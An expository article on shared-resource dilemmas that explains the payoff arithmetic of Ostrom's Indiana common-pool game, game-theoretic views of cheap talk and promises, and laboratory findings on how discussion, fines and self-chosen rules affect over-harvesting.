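# Communication and negotiated agreements in shared-resource dilemmas

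## The shared-resource problem in one worked example

A common-pool resource is hard to keep people out of, and whatever one user takes is gone for the others. Fishing grounds, forests, pastures, irrigation canals and aquifers are the usual examples. Public goods such as national defence are just as hard to keep people out of, but one citizen's safety does not use up another's. Private goods such as food and clothing do get used up, but their owner can easily keep them from others. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) recounts how she and Vincent Ostrom added common-pool resources to the economists' older list of goods because these resources get used up like private goods but are as hard to keep people out of as public goods.

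People who share such a resource tend to overuse it when each decides alone, because a harvester keeps all of an extra catch while the damage falls on everybody. A fish population may then collapse, or a forest may stop growing enough trees to replace those cut (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002, *The Drama of the Commons*). This is a social dilemma, in which each person gains by taking more whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone does so.

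The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its popular name, the tragedy of the commons, in 1968. Ostrom (1999) writes in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* that many policy analysts agreed with Hardin that users cannot solve the problem themselves and need an outside authority to impose rules. By 1999, field studies had found many local groups that had made workable rules of their own, and others that continued to overuse their shared resources.

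Not every common-pool resource poses a dilemma. A lake with few anglers and plenty of fish, for example, does not. In *The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems*, Gardner, Ostrom and Walker (1990) use the word "dilemma" only when users' separate choices lead to a poor result and a better, achievable one exists.

The obvious remedy is for the users to talk and agree on a quota, the amount that each may take in a period. The agreement is binding if something other than the users' good will prevents or penalises a breach. Otherwise, their promises are what economists call cheap talk, which means messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and do not themselves change any payoff. Standard game theory assumes that players care only about their own earnings. Under that assumption, cheap talk should have no effect in a social dilemma, because a fisher who has promised to take little still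 earns more by taking a lot, and the other fishers know it.

Yet talk helps, often a great deal. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, treated this as a puzzle about credible commitment. Political theory often assumes that people cannot commit themselves to resisting strong temptation unless someone enforces the promise, yet users of real fisheries and pastures often seem to manage it. (The title answers Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are but words.) Others have since taken up the idea. Mestelman, Schott and Zhang (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, say a major thesis of this work is that non-binding communication may be enough for users to manage a commons efficiently with no outside regulator. The strength of the temptation, and how much a group stands to gain by resisting it, are easiest to see in numbers.

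### The Indiana game

Ostrom and two economists at Indiana University, James Walker and Roy Gardner, built a laboratory game that strips the problem down to arithmetic. Eight people sit at computer terminals. In each round every player receives the same number of tokens, 10 in some sessions and 25 in others, and divides them between two "markets". The first pays a safe 5 cents per token, much as a factory job pays a fixed wage. The second is the common resource. If the group as a whole invests X tokens in it, the resource yields

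23X − 0.25X² cents,

and each player receives a part of that yield in proportion to the tokens he or she put in. The instructions do not mention fish or timber. The players know the payoff function and have look-up tables to help with the sums, and a session runs for 20 to 30 rounds. (Ostrom's 1999 article prints the second coefficient as 25, evidently a lost decimal point. EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, has 0.25, and only that figure reproduces the published predictions.)

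Divide the yield by X and each token in the resource turns out to earn 23 − 0.25X cents. The first token earns almost 23 cents, and every further token lowers the return on all of them by a quarter of a cent. Since a token is worth 5 cents anyway, what matters is the surplus over the safe return. A player who invests x tokens makes a surplus of

x(18 − 0.25X) cents.

The group's surplus is 18X − 0.25X². It grows until one more token adds nothing, which happens when 18 − 0.5X = 0, or X = 36. This is the group optimum, the total harvest that gives the group its highest return. The surplus there is 324 cents a round, or 40.5 cents each if the eight players split the 36 tokens equally, at 4.5 each.

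A player who thinks only of his or her own earnings tries to maximize a surplus of x(18 − 0.25Y − 0.25x), where Y is the number of tokens the other seven have invested. This surplus is largest at x = 36 − Y/2. If all eight reason this way and choose the same number, Y equals 7x, so x = 36 − 3.5x and x = 8. This is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The group invests 64 tokens, each token earns only 2 cents more than it would have in the safe market, and each player's surplus is 16 cents. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, puts the equilibrium at 39 percent of the joint optimum, or 128 of 324 cents.

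Repeating the game doesn't change the prediction, as long as everyone knows the game will end. In the last round, no choice can affect later play, so everyone invests 8. Choices in the round before therefore can't affect the last round, so everyone invests 8 then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The loss grows with the number of users. By the same algebra, n players keep a fraction 4n/(n + 1)² of the best surplus, so two players lose a ninth of it and twenty lose more than four fifths. Economists call this loss rent dissipation, meaning that users compete away the profit the resource could have given them.

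The percentages make the difference in pay look larger than it is because they leave out the safe return, which players collect whatever happens to the resource. With 10 tokens, a player earns 66 cents a round at the selfish equilibrium, almost three quarters of the 91 cents earned at the optimum. A group that invests more than 72 tokens in the resource earns less than if it had invested none, so its score is negative.

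The game also fits the definition of a social dilemma a little loosely. Taking more than 4.5 tokens pays only while the other seven players have invested fewer than 63 between them, an average of nine each. Beyond that, the resource is so crowded that a selfish player does better to take less. Gardner and colleagues therefore describe rent dissipation in fisheries as close to, but not equivalent to, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the textbook game in which betrayal always pays. The difference hardly matters near the group optimum, where players make agreements.

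### What a broken promise is worth

Suppose the eight players have talked and agreed on 4.5 tokens each. One of them considers defecting, which here means taking more than agreed. The other seven have 31.5 tokens in the resource, so the defector's best reply is 36 − 15.75, or about 20 tokens. The defector's surplus rises from 40.5 to 102.5 cents, a gain of 62 cents in a single round. The other seven drop to about 23 cents each and lose 122 cents between them, roughly twice what the defector gains.

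A player with only 10 tokens cannot put in that many. Putting all 10 into the resource raises that player's surplus by 36 cents, to about 76 cents, and leaves the others with 34 cents each.

| What the players do | Total invested | Surplus per token | Surplus per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| All invest 4.5 (group optimum) | 36 | 9 cents | 40.5 cents |
| All invest 8 (Nash equilibrium) | 64 | 2 cents | 16 cents |
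| Seven invest 4.5, one invests 20 | 51.5 | 5.1 cents | 102.5 for the defector, 23.1 for each of the others |
| Seven invest 4.5, one invests 10 | 41.5 | 7.6 cents | 76.3 for the defector, 34.3 for each of the others |

The other players have less reason to resent a smaller breach, because one token above the agreed 4.5 earns the defector 7.6 cents and costs each of them just over one cent.

The equilibrium is therefore the same with either endowment, but participants with 25 tokens have much more opportunity to defect. Ostrom compares the 10-token sessions to farmers cutting trees with handsaws and the 25-token sessions to farmers using chain saws, and attributes the more frequent defections in the 25-token sessions to greater temptation.

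Ostrom reports that players in the 25-token sessions received only half of what their computers showed, which kept earnings roughly level with those in the 10-token sessions. A 25-token player at the equilibrium has 125 cents in safe returns plus 16 in surplus, and the reported pay is 70 cents, about half of the 141-cent total. In real money, the best breach was worth about 31 cents to a player with 25 tokens and about 36 cents to a player with 10, so the cash temptation was slightly smaller in the sessions with more defection.

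The temptation to defect did grow relative to the stakes of the agreement. Moving from the equilibrium to the optimum earns each player 24.5 cents on the screen. The best breach is worth about two and a half times that to a player with 25 tokens, compared with one and a half times to a player with 10. A single defector can also do more damage, wiping out 43 percent of each other player's surplus with 25 tokens, compared with 15 percent with 10. A cautious player therefore has more reason to fear being the only one who keeps the promise. We cannot tell from the payoffs alone whether greed or fear matters more.

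Even if nobody cheats, the players still have to divide the investment, and tokens come whole, so nobody can invest 4.5. To reach 36 exactly, four players must invest 4 and four must invest 5. Every token earns a surplus of 9 cents, so the first four make 36 cents each while the others make 45. Somebody has to decide who gets the larger share, or the players have to take turns. They could also settle for an equal rule. If everybody invests 4, or everybody invests 5, each player's surplus is 40 cents, only half a cent below the ideal average. An equal rule could reduce the surplus more where users differ in what they own or need, but even in this game the group has to settle both a total and a way of dividing it. Ostrom reports that the players discussed how many tokens would earn the group the most and what formula would share them out.

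### When the resource has to grow back

The Indiana game is static, meaning that the resource is fully restored each round, however badly the group overinvested in the last one. In a fishery, one season's harvest affects the next. Gardner and colleagues separate the stock (the fish in the water) from the flow (the fish that people take out). A renewable stock lasts only while the harvest stays within its natural replacement rate. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each season grows by a quarter, up to a ceiling of 100 tonnes. A harvest of 20 tonnes leaves 80, which grow back to 100, so the fishers can take 20 tonnes every season. A harvest of 40 leaves 60, which grow to only 75, and from a stock of 75 the most they can take without shrinking it further is 15. One season of overfishing therefore cuts every later harvest from 20 tonnes to 15, unless the fishers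 take even less for a while and let the stock recover.

Restraint also becomes an investment whose returns go mostly to other people. Below the ceiling, a tonne left in the lake becomes 1.25 tonnes by the next season. If eight fishers then divide the fish equally, the one who left it there gets back about 0.16 of a tonne. So a group with a regrowing stock has to keep the resource alive as well as solve the static problem of crowding, and it may have no chance to learn from its mistakes. Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, tested an extreme version in which using the resource could destroy it permanently. Where the equilibrium carried a substantial risk of destruction, the groups destroyed the resource in every case, usually quickly. Even when a completely safe equilibrium with nearly the best possible returns was available, they did not settle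 on it.

This difference affects what researchers measure. In static games, they can easily report a group's surplus as a percentage of the maximum, while studies of regrowing stocks often count how many groups still have a resource at the end. A group can keep its resource to the end and still harvest far less than it could have.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the puzzle

Theory predicts what non-binding messages should do if everyone pursues their own payoff, and shows which assumption would have to be relaxed for them to do more. Laboratory experiments come closer to showing which assumption fails in actual people. An experimenter can hold the payoffs fixed and vary only the communication: none, one-shot communication (a single discussion before a series of decisions) or repeated communication (a discussion before every decision). Any difference in harvests is then an effect of the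 communication. However, the players are usually strangers with a few dollars at stake, so field experiments with fishers, herders and foresters are needed to test whether the effect holds among people who live from the resource and will meet again.

Artificial agents allow a different sort of test. A reinforcement learner is a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. It starts with no language and no concept of a promise, so researchers can give it a message channel, an extra output that other agents receive as input, to test whether useful communication can arise from reward alone. Language-model agents, by contrast, are large language models prompted to play a part, speak and choose actions. They were trained on a great deal of human writing about promises and fairness, and in simulations such as the GovSim fishery they can negotiate harvest limits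 in ordinary sentences. Researchers can rerun such a simulation without the conversation to see whether the stock still lasts, or compare what an agent said it would take with what it took. A fall in harvests after a discussion does not by itself show that the agents treated anything they said as binding.

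## What theory says non-binding messages can do

Suppose the eight players in the Indiana game talk before playing a single round. Each cares only about his or her own earnings, and they all know this. One player promises to invest only 4.5 tokens. If she can earn more by investing more, she will, because the promise doesn't affect her payoff. The others can work this out, so they learn nothing from the promise and ignore it. She expects this, so she has no reason to choose one message over another. All eight then invest what they would have invested without talking.

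*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the argument in its simplest form, as a prisoner's dilemma between two business partners, Susan and Roberto. They earn 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker earns 8 and the other earns 5. Susan tells Roberto that she will work hard and expects him to do the same. But each partner earns one more by slacking, whatever the other does, so Roberto does better by slacking even if he believes her.

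In the Indiana game, a player's best choice does depend on what the others do, so a believable promise to invest less could lead the others to invest more. A player who expects the other seven to invest 8 tokens each does best with 8, while one who trusts them to invest only 4.5 each does best with about 20. Threats don't help either. A player with 25 tokens might announce an investment of 20 to frighten the rest into holding back. If the other seven believed this and adjusted to one another, they would invest 6.5 each. But the threatener would then do best with about 13, so the others have no reason to believe the threat. With or without talking, 64 tokens is the only total at which nobody wants to change their investment.

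When players know that a repeated game will end, theory predicts that discussion will not change their investments, whether they talk once or twenty times. Backward induction, which reasons from the last round back to the first, predicts that each player will invest 8 tokens in every round. An offer to hold back tomorrow if the others hold back today is therefore worthless, because everyone will invest 8 tomorrow whatever anyone says or does today.

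This argument fails unless players care only about their own earnings and are sure that the others do too, breaking one's word carries no penalty, and everyone knows which round is the last.

### When words carry information

Cheap talk can convey information in some games. Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm that is hiring Sally for either a demanding or an undemanding job and does not know her ability. If she would enjoy the demanding job only when her ability is high, she has no reason to lie. She tells the firm her ability, the firm believes her, and both gain. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the firm learns nothing.

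Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between, where interests agree only partly. In the standard example, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a receiver tries to choose an action equal to it. The sender would like the action to be higher than the true number by a fixed amount b, the bias. Exact reports cannot work, because the receiver would subtract b and the sender would then exaggerate more. But the sender can still give a rough report. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the number falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them. The theorem stands.)

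If the bias, b, is 0.1, the sender can use two messages, "low" for numbers below a boundary a and "high" for numbers above it. A receiver who hears "low" chooses the middle of the lower interval, a/2, and one who hears "high" chooses the middle of the upper interval, (1 + a)/2. A sender whose number is exactly a must be indifferent between these actions, so the sender's ideal action, a + b, must lie halfway between them. This gives a = 1/2 − 2b, or 0.3. A sender whose number is 0.25 would like an action of 0.35. Saying "low" produces 0.15, which is closer to 0.35 than the 0.65 that "high" produces, so the sender tells the truth.

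The number of intervals, N, is at most the largest whole number for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, where b is the bias. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates that a bias of 0.05 allows three intervals and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, in which case the sender conveys nothing.

Like the Sally who wants the better job either way, people who share a resource often want each other to take less, whatever the true state of the stock. Foerster and van der Weele (2018), in *Denial and Alarmism in Collective Action Problems*, model two people with private information about how much a public good is worth. Each has a reason for "alarmism", exaggerating the good's value so that the other will contribute more. A fisher who warns that the lake is close to collapse may have the same motive.

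People also have incentives to be dishonest about their own preferences. Kenkel (2019) finds that these incentives are strongest when every contribution adds to the value of a joint project, because people then say whatever will make others contribute most. Kenkel contrasts this with projects in which some contributions may be worth nothing on their own, such as those that must reach a threshold. In the Indiana game, every token that one player holds back raises the return on everyone else's, which makes it the case least favourable to honesty. A fishery that collapses below some critical stock may be closer to the threshold case.

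The ability to exclude people may matter too. *Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?* compares public goods with club goods, which members can deny to outsiders. With enough rounds, cheap talk can lead to an efficient outcome for a club good, but for a public good it conveys no information in any equilibrium. Like a public good, a common-pool resource is hard to exclude people from.

Even when interests agree completely, theory does not guarantee that anyone will listen. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker may as well make meaningless noises, and if the speaker makes meaningless noises, the listener is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when interests agree and people share a language. People start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker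 would want them to believe it. (A learning program that starts without a language has no usual meanings to start from.)

### Talking about plans

Farrell and Rabin give two tests for messages about what people will do, such as quota agreements. A message is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out whenever the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two friends want to eat together and one names a restaurant, the message passes both tests. A promise to invest 4.5 tokens in a single round of the Indiana game is not self-committing, because the speaker would rather invest about 20 if the others hold back. If she hopes the promise will get them to hold back, it is not self-signalling either, because she wants them to believe it whatever she plans to do.

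The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this second problem can make talk useless even when cooperation is an equilibrium. The usual illustration is a stag hunt. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, earn 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she earns nothing and the rabbit hunter earns 8. Artemis will want to hunt stag if she expects Calliope to do so, which makes her promise to hunt stag self-committing. But even if she secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she will then earn 8 instead of 7. Since Artemis would make the promise either way, Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it. Yet hunting stag is worth the risk to Calliope only if the chance that Artemis will join her is more than seven in eight.

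Farrell and Rabin took this objection seriously but suspected that talk would work anyway. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that the objection is compelling if Artemis has already chosen her prey when she speaks, but less clearly so if she speaks before choosing.

Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested both ideas on students in Barcelona, who played stag hunts with changing, anonymous partners. One player in each pair could send a written message. When senders wrote before choosing, each player made the risky, cooperative move 94 percent of the time after a message announcing it. Without messages, 35 percent of choices were cooperative. When senders had to choose before writing, players cooperated 52 percent of the time after a cooperative message, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages. People seem to consider Aumann's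 objection mainly when the situation draws their attention to it.

The same kind of message did little in a prisoner's dilemma. Senders announced cooperation 80 percent of the time, yet 90 percent of choices were defections. That is close to what standard theory predicts, although a tick on a form from an anonymous stranger is very limited communication. Defecting against a cooperator was worth one and a half times as much as the gain from mutual cooperation, about the same ratio as in the Indiana game with 10 tokens.

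### A game with no known end

If the users of a resource do not know when their dealings will end, keeping an agreement can be an equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin discuss two rival firms, one of which proposes that both cut their output. They interpret the proposal as a trigger strategy, in which both firms hold back until one cheats, and then both return to selfish play for good.

The same strategy can work in the Indiana game. Suppose there is always some chance of another round, and the players agree to invest 4.5 tokens each until the group's total shows that somebody has invested more, and 8 each from then on. A player with 25 tokens who cheats gains 62 cents at once and loses 24.5 cents in every later round. Cheating is therefore unprofitable if players expect at least 2.5 more rounds on average, which requires a 72 percent chance of another round each time. With 10 tokens, the gain is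 only 36 cents, and a 59 percent chance is enough.

A less ambitious quota is easier to sustain. If everyone invests 6 tokens, each player's surplus is 36 cents, only 4.5 cents below the optimum. A player with 25 tokens can gain at most about 20 cents by breaching the quota, so expecting about one more round is enough to deter a breach.

Investing 8 tokens forever is still an equilibrium, and so are many of the quotas in between. Talk can now help the players settle on a better equilibrium without changing any payoffs. The proposal still fails Aumann's test. A player with 25 tokens who talks the other seven into holding back for one round, then cheats, earns a surplus of 102.5 cents instead of 16, even if they never trust him again. Farrell and Rabin point out that the proposal would be self-signalling if the punishment left a cheat sufficiently worse off than with no agreement at all. They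 also note that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and that experiments generally support this caution.

When there are several good equilibria, people can also disagree about which one to choose. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) studies firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Talk helped the firms coordinate, but even a small conflict of interest prevented complete coordination. Eight players who must divide 36 whole tokens cannot do so equally, so they have this kind of conflict over who gets the larger shares.

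### Uncertainty about the other players

Backward induction also fails if players are not sure that everyone else is selfish. Some may be conditional cooperators, who prefer to limit their use of the resource as long as others do. Farrell and Rabin mention evidence that many people treat a prisoner's dilemma with moderate stakes as though cooperating with a cooperator had a psychological reward.

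Suppose two rounds remain, and seven players will invest 4.5 tokens each until somebody breaks the agreement. The eighth player is selfish and has 25 tokens. Cheating now earns him a surplus of 102.5 cents in this round and 16 in the next. Waiting earns him 40.5 cents now and 102.5 in the last round, which is 24.5 cents better overall. A selfish player who believes that the others are conditional cooperators therefore has good reason to behave like one until the last round.

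It is less clear that talk can reveal a player's type. In *Cheap Talk is Not Cheap*, Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli model two players who do not know each other's type. A selfish type always does best by acting selfishly, while a conditional cooperator wants to do whatever the partner does and likes mutual cooperation best. Before acting, each player can signal an intention to cooperate. Both types benefit when their partner cooperates, so if the signal is free, the selfish type has reason to send it too. The signal can separate the types only if sending it falsely leaves the selfish player worse off. Free talk might still help conditional cooperators act together if they are already fairly optimistic about their partner.

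### A cost for breaking a promise

Breaking one's word may be unpleasant in itself. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explores a related idea for false statements about private information. For promises, the simplest model subtracts an amount c from the payoff of anyone who takes more than promised. A player then keeps the promise if c is greater than the gain from breaking it. When everyone else invests 4.5 tokens, this gain is about 36 cents for a player with 10 tokens and 62 cents for a player with 25. Because the promise can hold even in the last round, backward induction no longer rules out cooperation in earlier rounds. People with a large enough c would not need an outside enforcer even under strong temptation, contrary to the view that Ostrom and colleagues set out to test.

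Suppose c, the cost of breaking a promise, is 40 cents for every player. In the model, all eight players keep their promises when they have 10 tokens each. With 25 tokens each, one player cheats and the other seven keep their promises, because the first breach makes the resource more crowded and a second breach less profitable. Once one player has invested 20 tokens, another would gain only about 16 cents by cheating, less than the 40 cents it would cost. In practice, people may feel less bound by a promise after someone else has broken theirs, in which case c would shrink and others might cheat too.

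Ostrom's comparison of the two endowments does not fit this simple model well. In real money, players with 25 tokens could gain slightly less from the best breach than players with 10. If c were a fixed amount of real money, the players with 25 tokens should have defected slightly less often, but they defected more often. Perhaps the players thought in the cents shown on screen, or perhaps c depends on how they expect others to behave.

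### Cheap talk in evolutionary models

Evolutionary models do without the assumption that players reason about each other's motives. Each player follows a fixed strategy and tends to copy others who earn more. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, used a model of this kind in which players meet in pairs. They first signal an intention to cooperate or stay silent, then decide whether to help their partner at some cost to themselves. The model has four strategies:

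- Unconditional cooperators signal and always help.
- Conditional cooperators signal but help only partners who also signalled.
- Unconditional defectors stay silent and never help.
- Strategic defectors signal but never help.

Conditional cooperators and strategic defectors also pay a reasoning cost, which stands for the mental effort of responding to signals or faking them.

When any player could meet any other, talk could sustain cooperation only if differences in earnings had little influence on whom players copied. Otherwise, strategic defectors took over if reasoning did not reduce a player's payoff, while unconditional defectors took over if it reduced the payoff by 0.1, where mutual cooperation is worth 1.

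The result changed when Song and colleagues put 40,000 players on a grid where each met only four neighbours. Conditional cooperators formed clusters and displaced the silent defectors, whom they refused to help. Unconditional cooperators then displaced the conditional ones, because they received the same help without the reasoning cost. Defectors exploited the unconditional cooperators, which restarted the cycle. In a fairly strong dilemma, where exploiting a cooperator earned 1.2 instead of 1, unconditional cooperators survived only if the reasoning cost was between about 0.14 and 0.26. Below that range strategic defectors did too well, and above it unconditional defectors took over.

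*Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) models players who can use all eight possible combinations of signals and responses and who occasionally pick a strategy at random. On grids and two other kinds of network with about four neighbours per player, cooperation peaked when about one update in a thousand was random. Less randomness left populations stuck in defection for long periods, and more broke up clusters of cooperators too soon. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, cooperation was nearly complete without any randomness, and adding some only reduced it. Communication still failed to sustain cooperation when everyone could meet everyone, and randomness helped little if the dilemma was strong or reasoning carried a large penalty.

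These results are hard to apply directly to a shared resource. A cluster of cooperators on a grid can keep most of the benefits of cooperation to itself, but eight people who fish the same lake cannot, because any of them can catch a fish that another leaves behind. Their situation is closer to that of the populations in which talk failed, although a small group that meets repeatedly has other ways to protect itself.

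### Telling the explanations apart

If eight people talk, agree to invest 4.5 tokens each and keep to that agreement for ten rounds, theory implies that at least one premise of the original argument was false, but not which one. They may have expected to meet again, believed that the others were conditional cooperators, or disliked breaking their word.

These explanations differ more in how an agreement should break down. If players hold back only because of what they might lose in later rounds, telling them which round is the last should destroy the agreement immediately. Selfish players who imitate conditional cooperators should cheat at the end or shortly before it. People who dislike breaking promises should keep them even in the last round, but a discussion without promises should have little effect on them. Conditional cooperators may only need to hear that the others intend to hold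 back. Researchers have to watch people play to find out how common each kind of person is and how large c is for them.

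## Laboratory experiments in which harvesters may talk

Standard theory predicts that eight players of the Indiana game will invest a total of 64 tokens whether or not they talk first. Ostrom and colleagues tested this prediction on undergraduates at Indiana University, in their 1992 article and again in a 1994 book. The players made their decisions in silence for ten rounds. The experimenters then announced that the group would hold an open discussion before each remaining round. For these discussions, the players left their terminals and sat in a circle facing one another, then went back and invested in private. After every round they learned the group's total investment but not each person's, so they could tell that somebody had broken an agreement but not who.

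### How people play in silence

Ostrom reports that groups that could not communicate earned 37 percent of the maximum surplus when each member had 10 tokens, close to the 39 percent predicted at the Nash equilibrium. When each member had 25 tokens, the groups earned −3 percent, slightly less than if they had left the resource alone. Theory predicts the same total for both endowments and does not explain the difference.

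Even in the 10-token groups, where the average fits the theory, individuals rarely invested the predicted 8 tokens. Investment rose until the return collapsed, then fell, and rose again once the return had recovered. Players later told the experimenters that they had followed rules of thumb, such as investing more if the resource had paid over 5 cents a token in the last round and less if it had paid under 5. Some players with 10 tokens invested all of them whenever the last return was above 5 cents. In 1997 Peter Deadman programmed artificial agents with similar rules, and his simulated groups produced the same rises and falls in investment and the same gap between groups with different endowments.

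Players who could not talk were therefore not reasoning their way to the equilibrium. Discussion might help by showing confused players which total harvest pays best, even if nobody took the promises seriously.

### What discussion changed

When groups held a discussion before every round, those with 10 tokens earned close to 100 percent of the maximum. Their members invested more than they had agreed in only 19 of 368 choices, or 5 percent. Groups with 25 tokens earned 62 percent of the maximum on average, though this varied considerably between groups, and their members broke agreements 13 percent of the time.

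Other accounts of the same research give different figures. *Collective Action with Incomplete Commitment* (Schmitt, Swope and Walker 2000) reports 99 percent with repeated talk and 34 percent without it for 10 tokens, and 73 percent with it and 21 percent without it for 25 tokens. The figures without talk come from experiments that had no communication at all. *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (Ostrom 2005) reprints a table in which the 25-token groups earned −2 percent in the ten silent rounds before their discussions began and 73 percent in rounds 11 to 25. The book's text still gives 62 percent for the talking groups, without an explanation of the difference.

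Silent players with 25 tokens started badly and moved towards the predicted equilibrium in later rounds, so practice may account for some of the rise from −2 to 73 percent. A fairer comparison is with the groups that never talked, whose figure was 21 percent. By that measure, talk still added about 52 percentage points.

The table also suggests where the talking groups lost the other 27 percent. The average investment fell from 8.71 tokens per player to 5.65. If every group had invested exactly 5.65 tokens per player in every round, the payoff function implies that they would have earned about 93 percent. Most of the loss therefore came from groups or rounds that were far from the average, not from everybody investing slightly too much.

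Breaches were small, averaging 3.3 tokens. A breach of that size earns the cheat about 23 cents on the screen, compared with 62 cents for the most profitable breach, and costs each of the others less than 4 cents. Players who cared only about money and expected no consequences would have breached by more. Perhaps the cheats felt some reluctance or feared that a large jump in the total would end the agreement.

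The near-perfect result with 10 tokens may be unusual. Mestelman and colleagues compared the two Indiana settings with a later game that resembled the 10-token one, and found that when players could talk, the later game's results were closer to those of the 25-token groups.

### What the groups said

Groups usually agreed on a total investment and how to share it. Even those with 25 tokens had an agreement 95 percent of the time. If the next total exceeded the agreed amount, members scolded the unknown offender. Ostrom and her co-authors recall that a remark like "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to change the offender's behaviour.

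Ostrom thinks the players brought a norm of promise-keeping into the laboratory. They had no chance to form a community with its own norms, yet most cut back their harvests after merely promising to do so. They were openly angry when someone broke a promise, and offenders tended to return to the promised level after being scolded.

The threat of a trigger strategy did not hold these agreements together either. The players knew the session would last no more than two hours, and after a breach they complained and carried on.

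It is harder to tell which part of the discussion produced the effect, because the Indiana design introduced every part at once. Before each round, players could calculate the best total, make promises, see one another face to face and complain about the last round.

Schmitt and colleagues came closer to testing the scolding by giving the group outsiders to blame. Only six of the eight players could talk, and the other two sat in a separate room. When these outsiders could invest as much as they liked, the groups earned just 6 percent of the maximum in the talking rounds. The six insiders reached an agreement only 31 percent of the time and broke it half the time, exceeding it by an average of almost 8 tokens. When the experimenters restricted the outsiders to between 4 and 12 tokens, groups earned 80 percent. There were only three groups in each condition, but the difference is large. With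 unrestricted outsiders, an insider could cheat and let the other insiders suspect the outsiders. The insiders also had less reason to hold back, because the outsiders could take advantage of any restraint.

### One discussion or many

Some of the Indiana groups talked only once and then played in silence. According to EconPort, a single discussion raised the surplus, but the gain shrank after a couple of rounds, and repeated discussion worked better. People seem to need to keep talking to maintain an agreement, although this comparison does not show whether the groups needed to renew their promises, scold cheats or improve a poor plan.

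Outside the laboratory, meetings take time and somebody has to organize them. Ostrom and Walker, in *Communication in a Commons*, made groups pay for the chance to talk. This creates a second dilemma, because everyone benefits from a meeting whether or not they paid for it. In all three experiments, the cost made it harder for players to develop a joint strategy or to deal with cheats. Still, every group paid for some discussion and made significantly more efficient decisions as a result.

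Communication does not always help harvesters manage a resource. In *Shut Up and Fish*, harvesters belonged to teams that shared their catch equally. Equal sharing gives each member a reason to leave the fishing to teammates, and in teams of the right size this shirking can cancel out the usual tendency to overfish. In some conditions, talking reduced the shirking, so the harvesters fished harder and the surplus from the resource fell.

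### Talk compared with fines

In another series of Indiana experiments, the players could punish one another. Each player had 25 tokens, and this time the computer reported what each individual had invested. After ten rounds without communication, the experimenters let players pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. A selfish player should never do this in a game with a known end, since the fee is a certain loss and any improvement in behaviour benefits the whole group.

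Players paid to fine one another, and did so more often when the fee was low and when the fine was large relative to the fee. Most fines fell on players who invested heavily in the shared resource. But a few players who had been fined took what Ostrom calls "blind revenge" on light investors, whom they suspected of having fined them.

| Condition, with 25 tokens each | Surplus, % of maximum | After subtracting fees and fines | Rate of defection from agreements |
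|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | −3 | – | – |
| Discussion before every round | 62 | – | 13% |
| Fines without discussion | 39 | gain wiped out | – |
| One discussion, then fines | 85 | 69 | – |
| Groups that adopted their own fines | 93 | – | 4% |
| Groups that declined to adopt fines | 56 | – | 42% |

Fines without discussion raised the surplus to 39 percent, but the fees and fines used up the gain. Adding a single discussion at the start raised the surplus to 85 percent, or 69 percent after subtracting fees and fines. Groups that talked before every round without fines did about as well, at 62 or 73 percent depending on the figure used. Fines may have served the same purpose as the later discussions by giving players a way to respond to a breach.

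In the last two conditions, the experimenters brought back people who had already played with fines and let them hold a "convention" to decide together how much to invest, whether to have fines, and how large the fees and fines should be. Theory gives little reason to expect this to work either, because everyone benefits from good rules whether or not they help write them. Four of the six groups adopted fines of between 10 cents and a dollar. These four groups earned 93 percent of the maximum, and their members broke the agreement only 4 percent of the time.

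The two groups that declined fines earned 56 percent, and their defection rate was 42 percent. This does not show that fines would have helped them, because the groups chose for themselves, and players who trust one another enough to agree on fines may also be better at keeping promises. All the players given this choice had more experience than those in the other conditions, so the 93 percent is hard to compare with the rest of the table.

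A different system of fines worked well without discussion. Ostrom describes an experiment in which Marco Casari and Charles Plott borrowed the rules that villages in the Italian Alps had used for centuries to govern their commons. Students at Caltech could pay to inspect another player's harvest. If that player had taken more than an announced amount, the player paid the inspector a fine. Without inspections, groups earned 28 percent of the maximum. With strong fines they earned 94 percent, or 77 percent after subtracting the cost of inspecting.

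Standard theory can explain this result, because the strong fines made overuse unprofitable and inspectors could earn money by catching offenders. In the Indiana version, whoever imposed a fine paid to do so for everyone else's benefit. The poor results there are therefore evidence only about fines of that kind, rather than enforcement in general.

### A resource that grows back

In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, including Ostrom, replaced the static resource in these games with one that players can exhaust.

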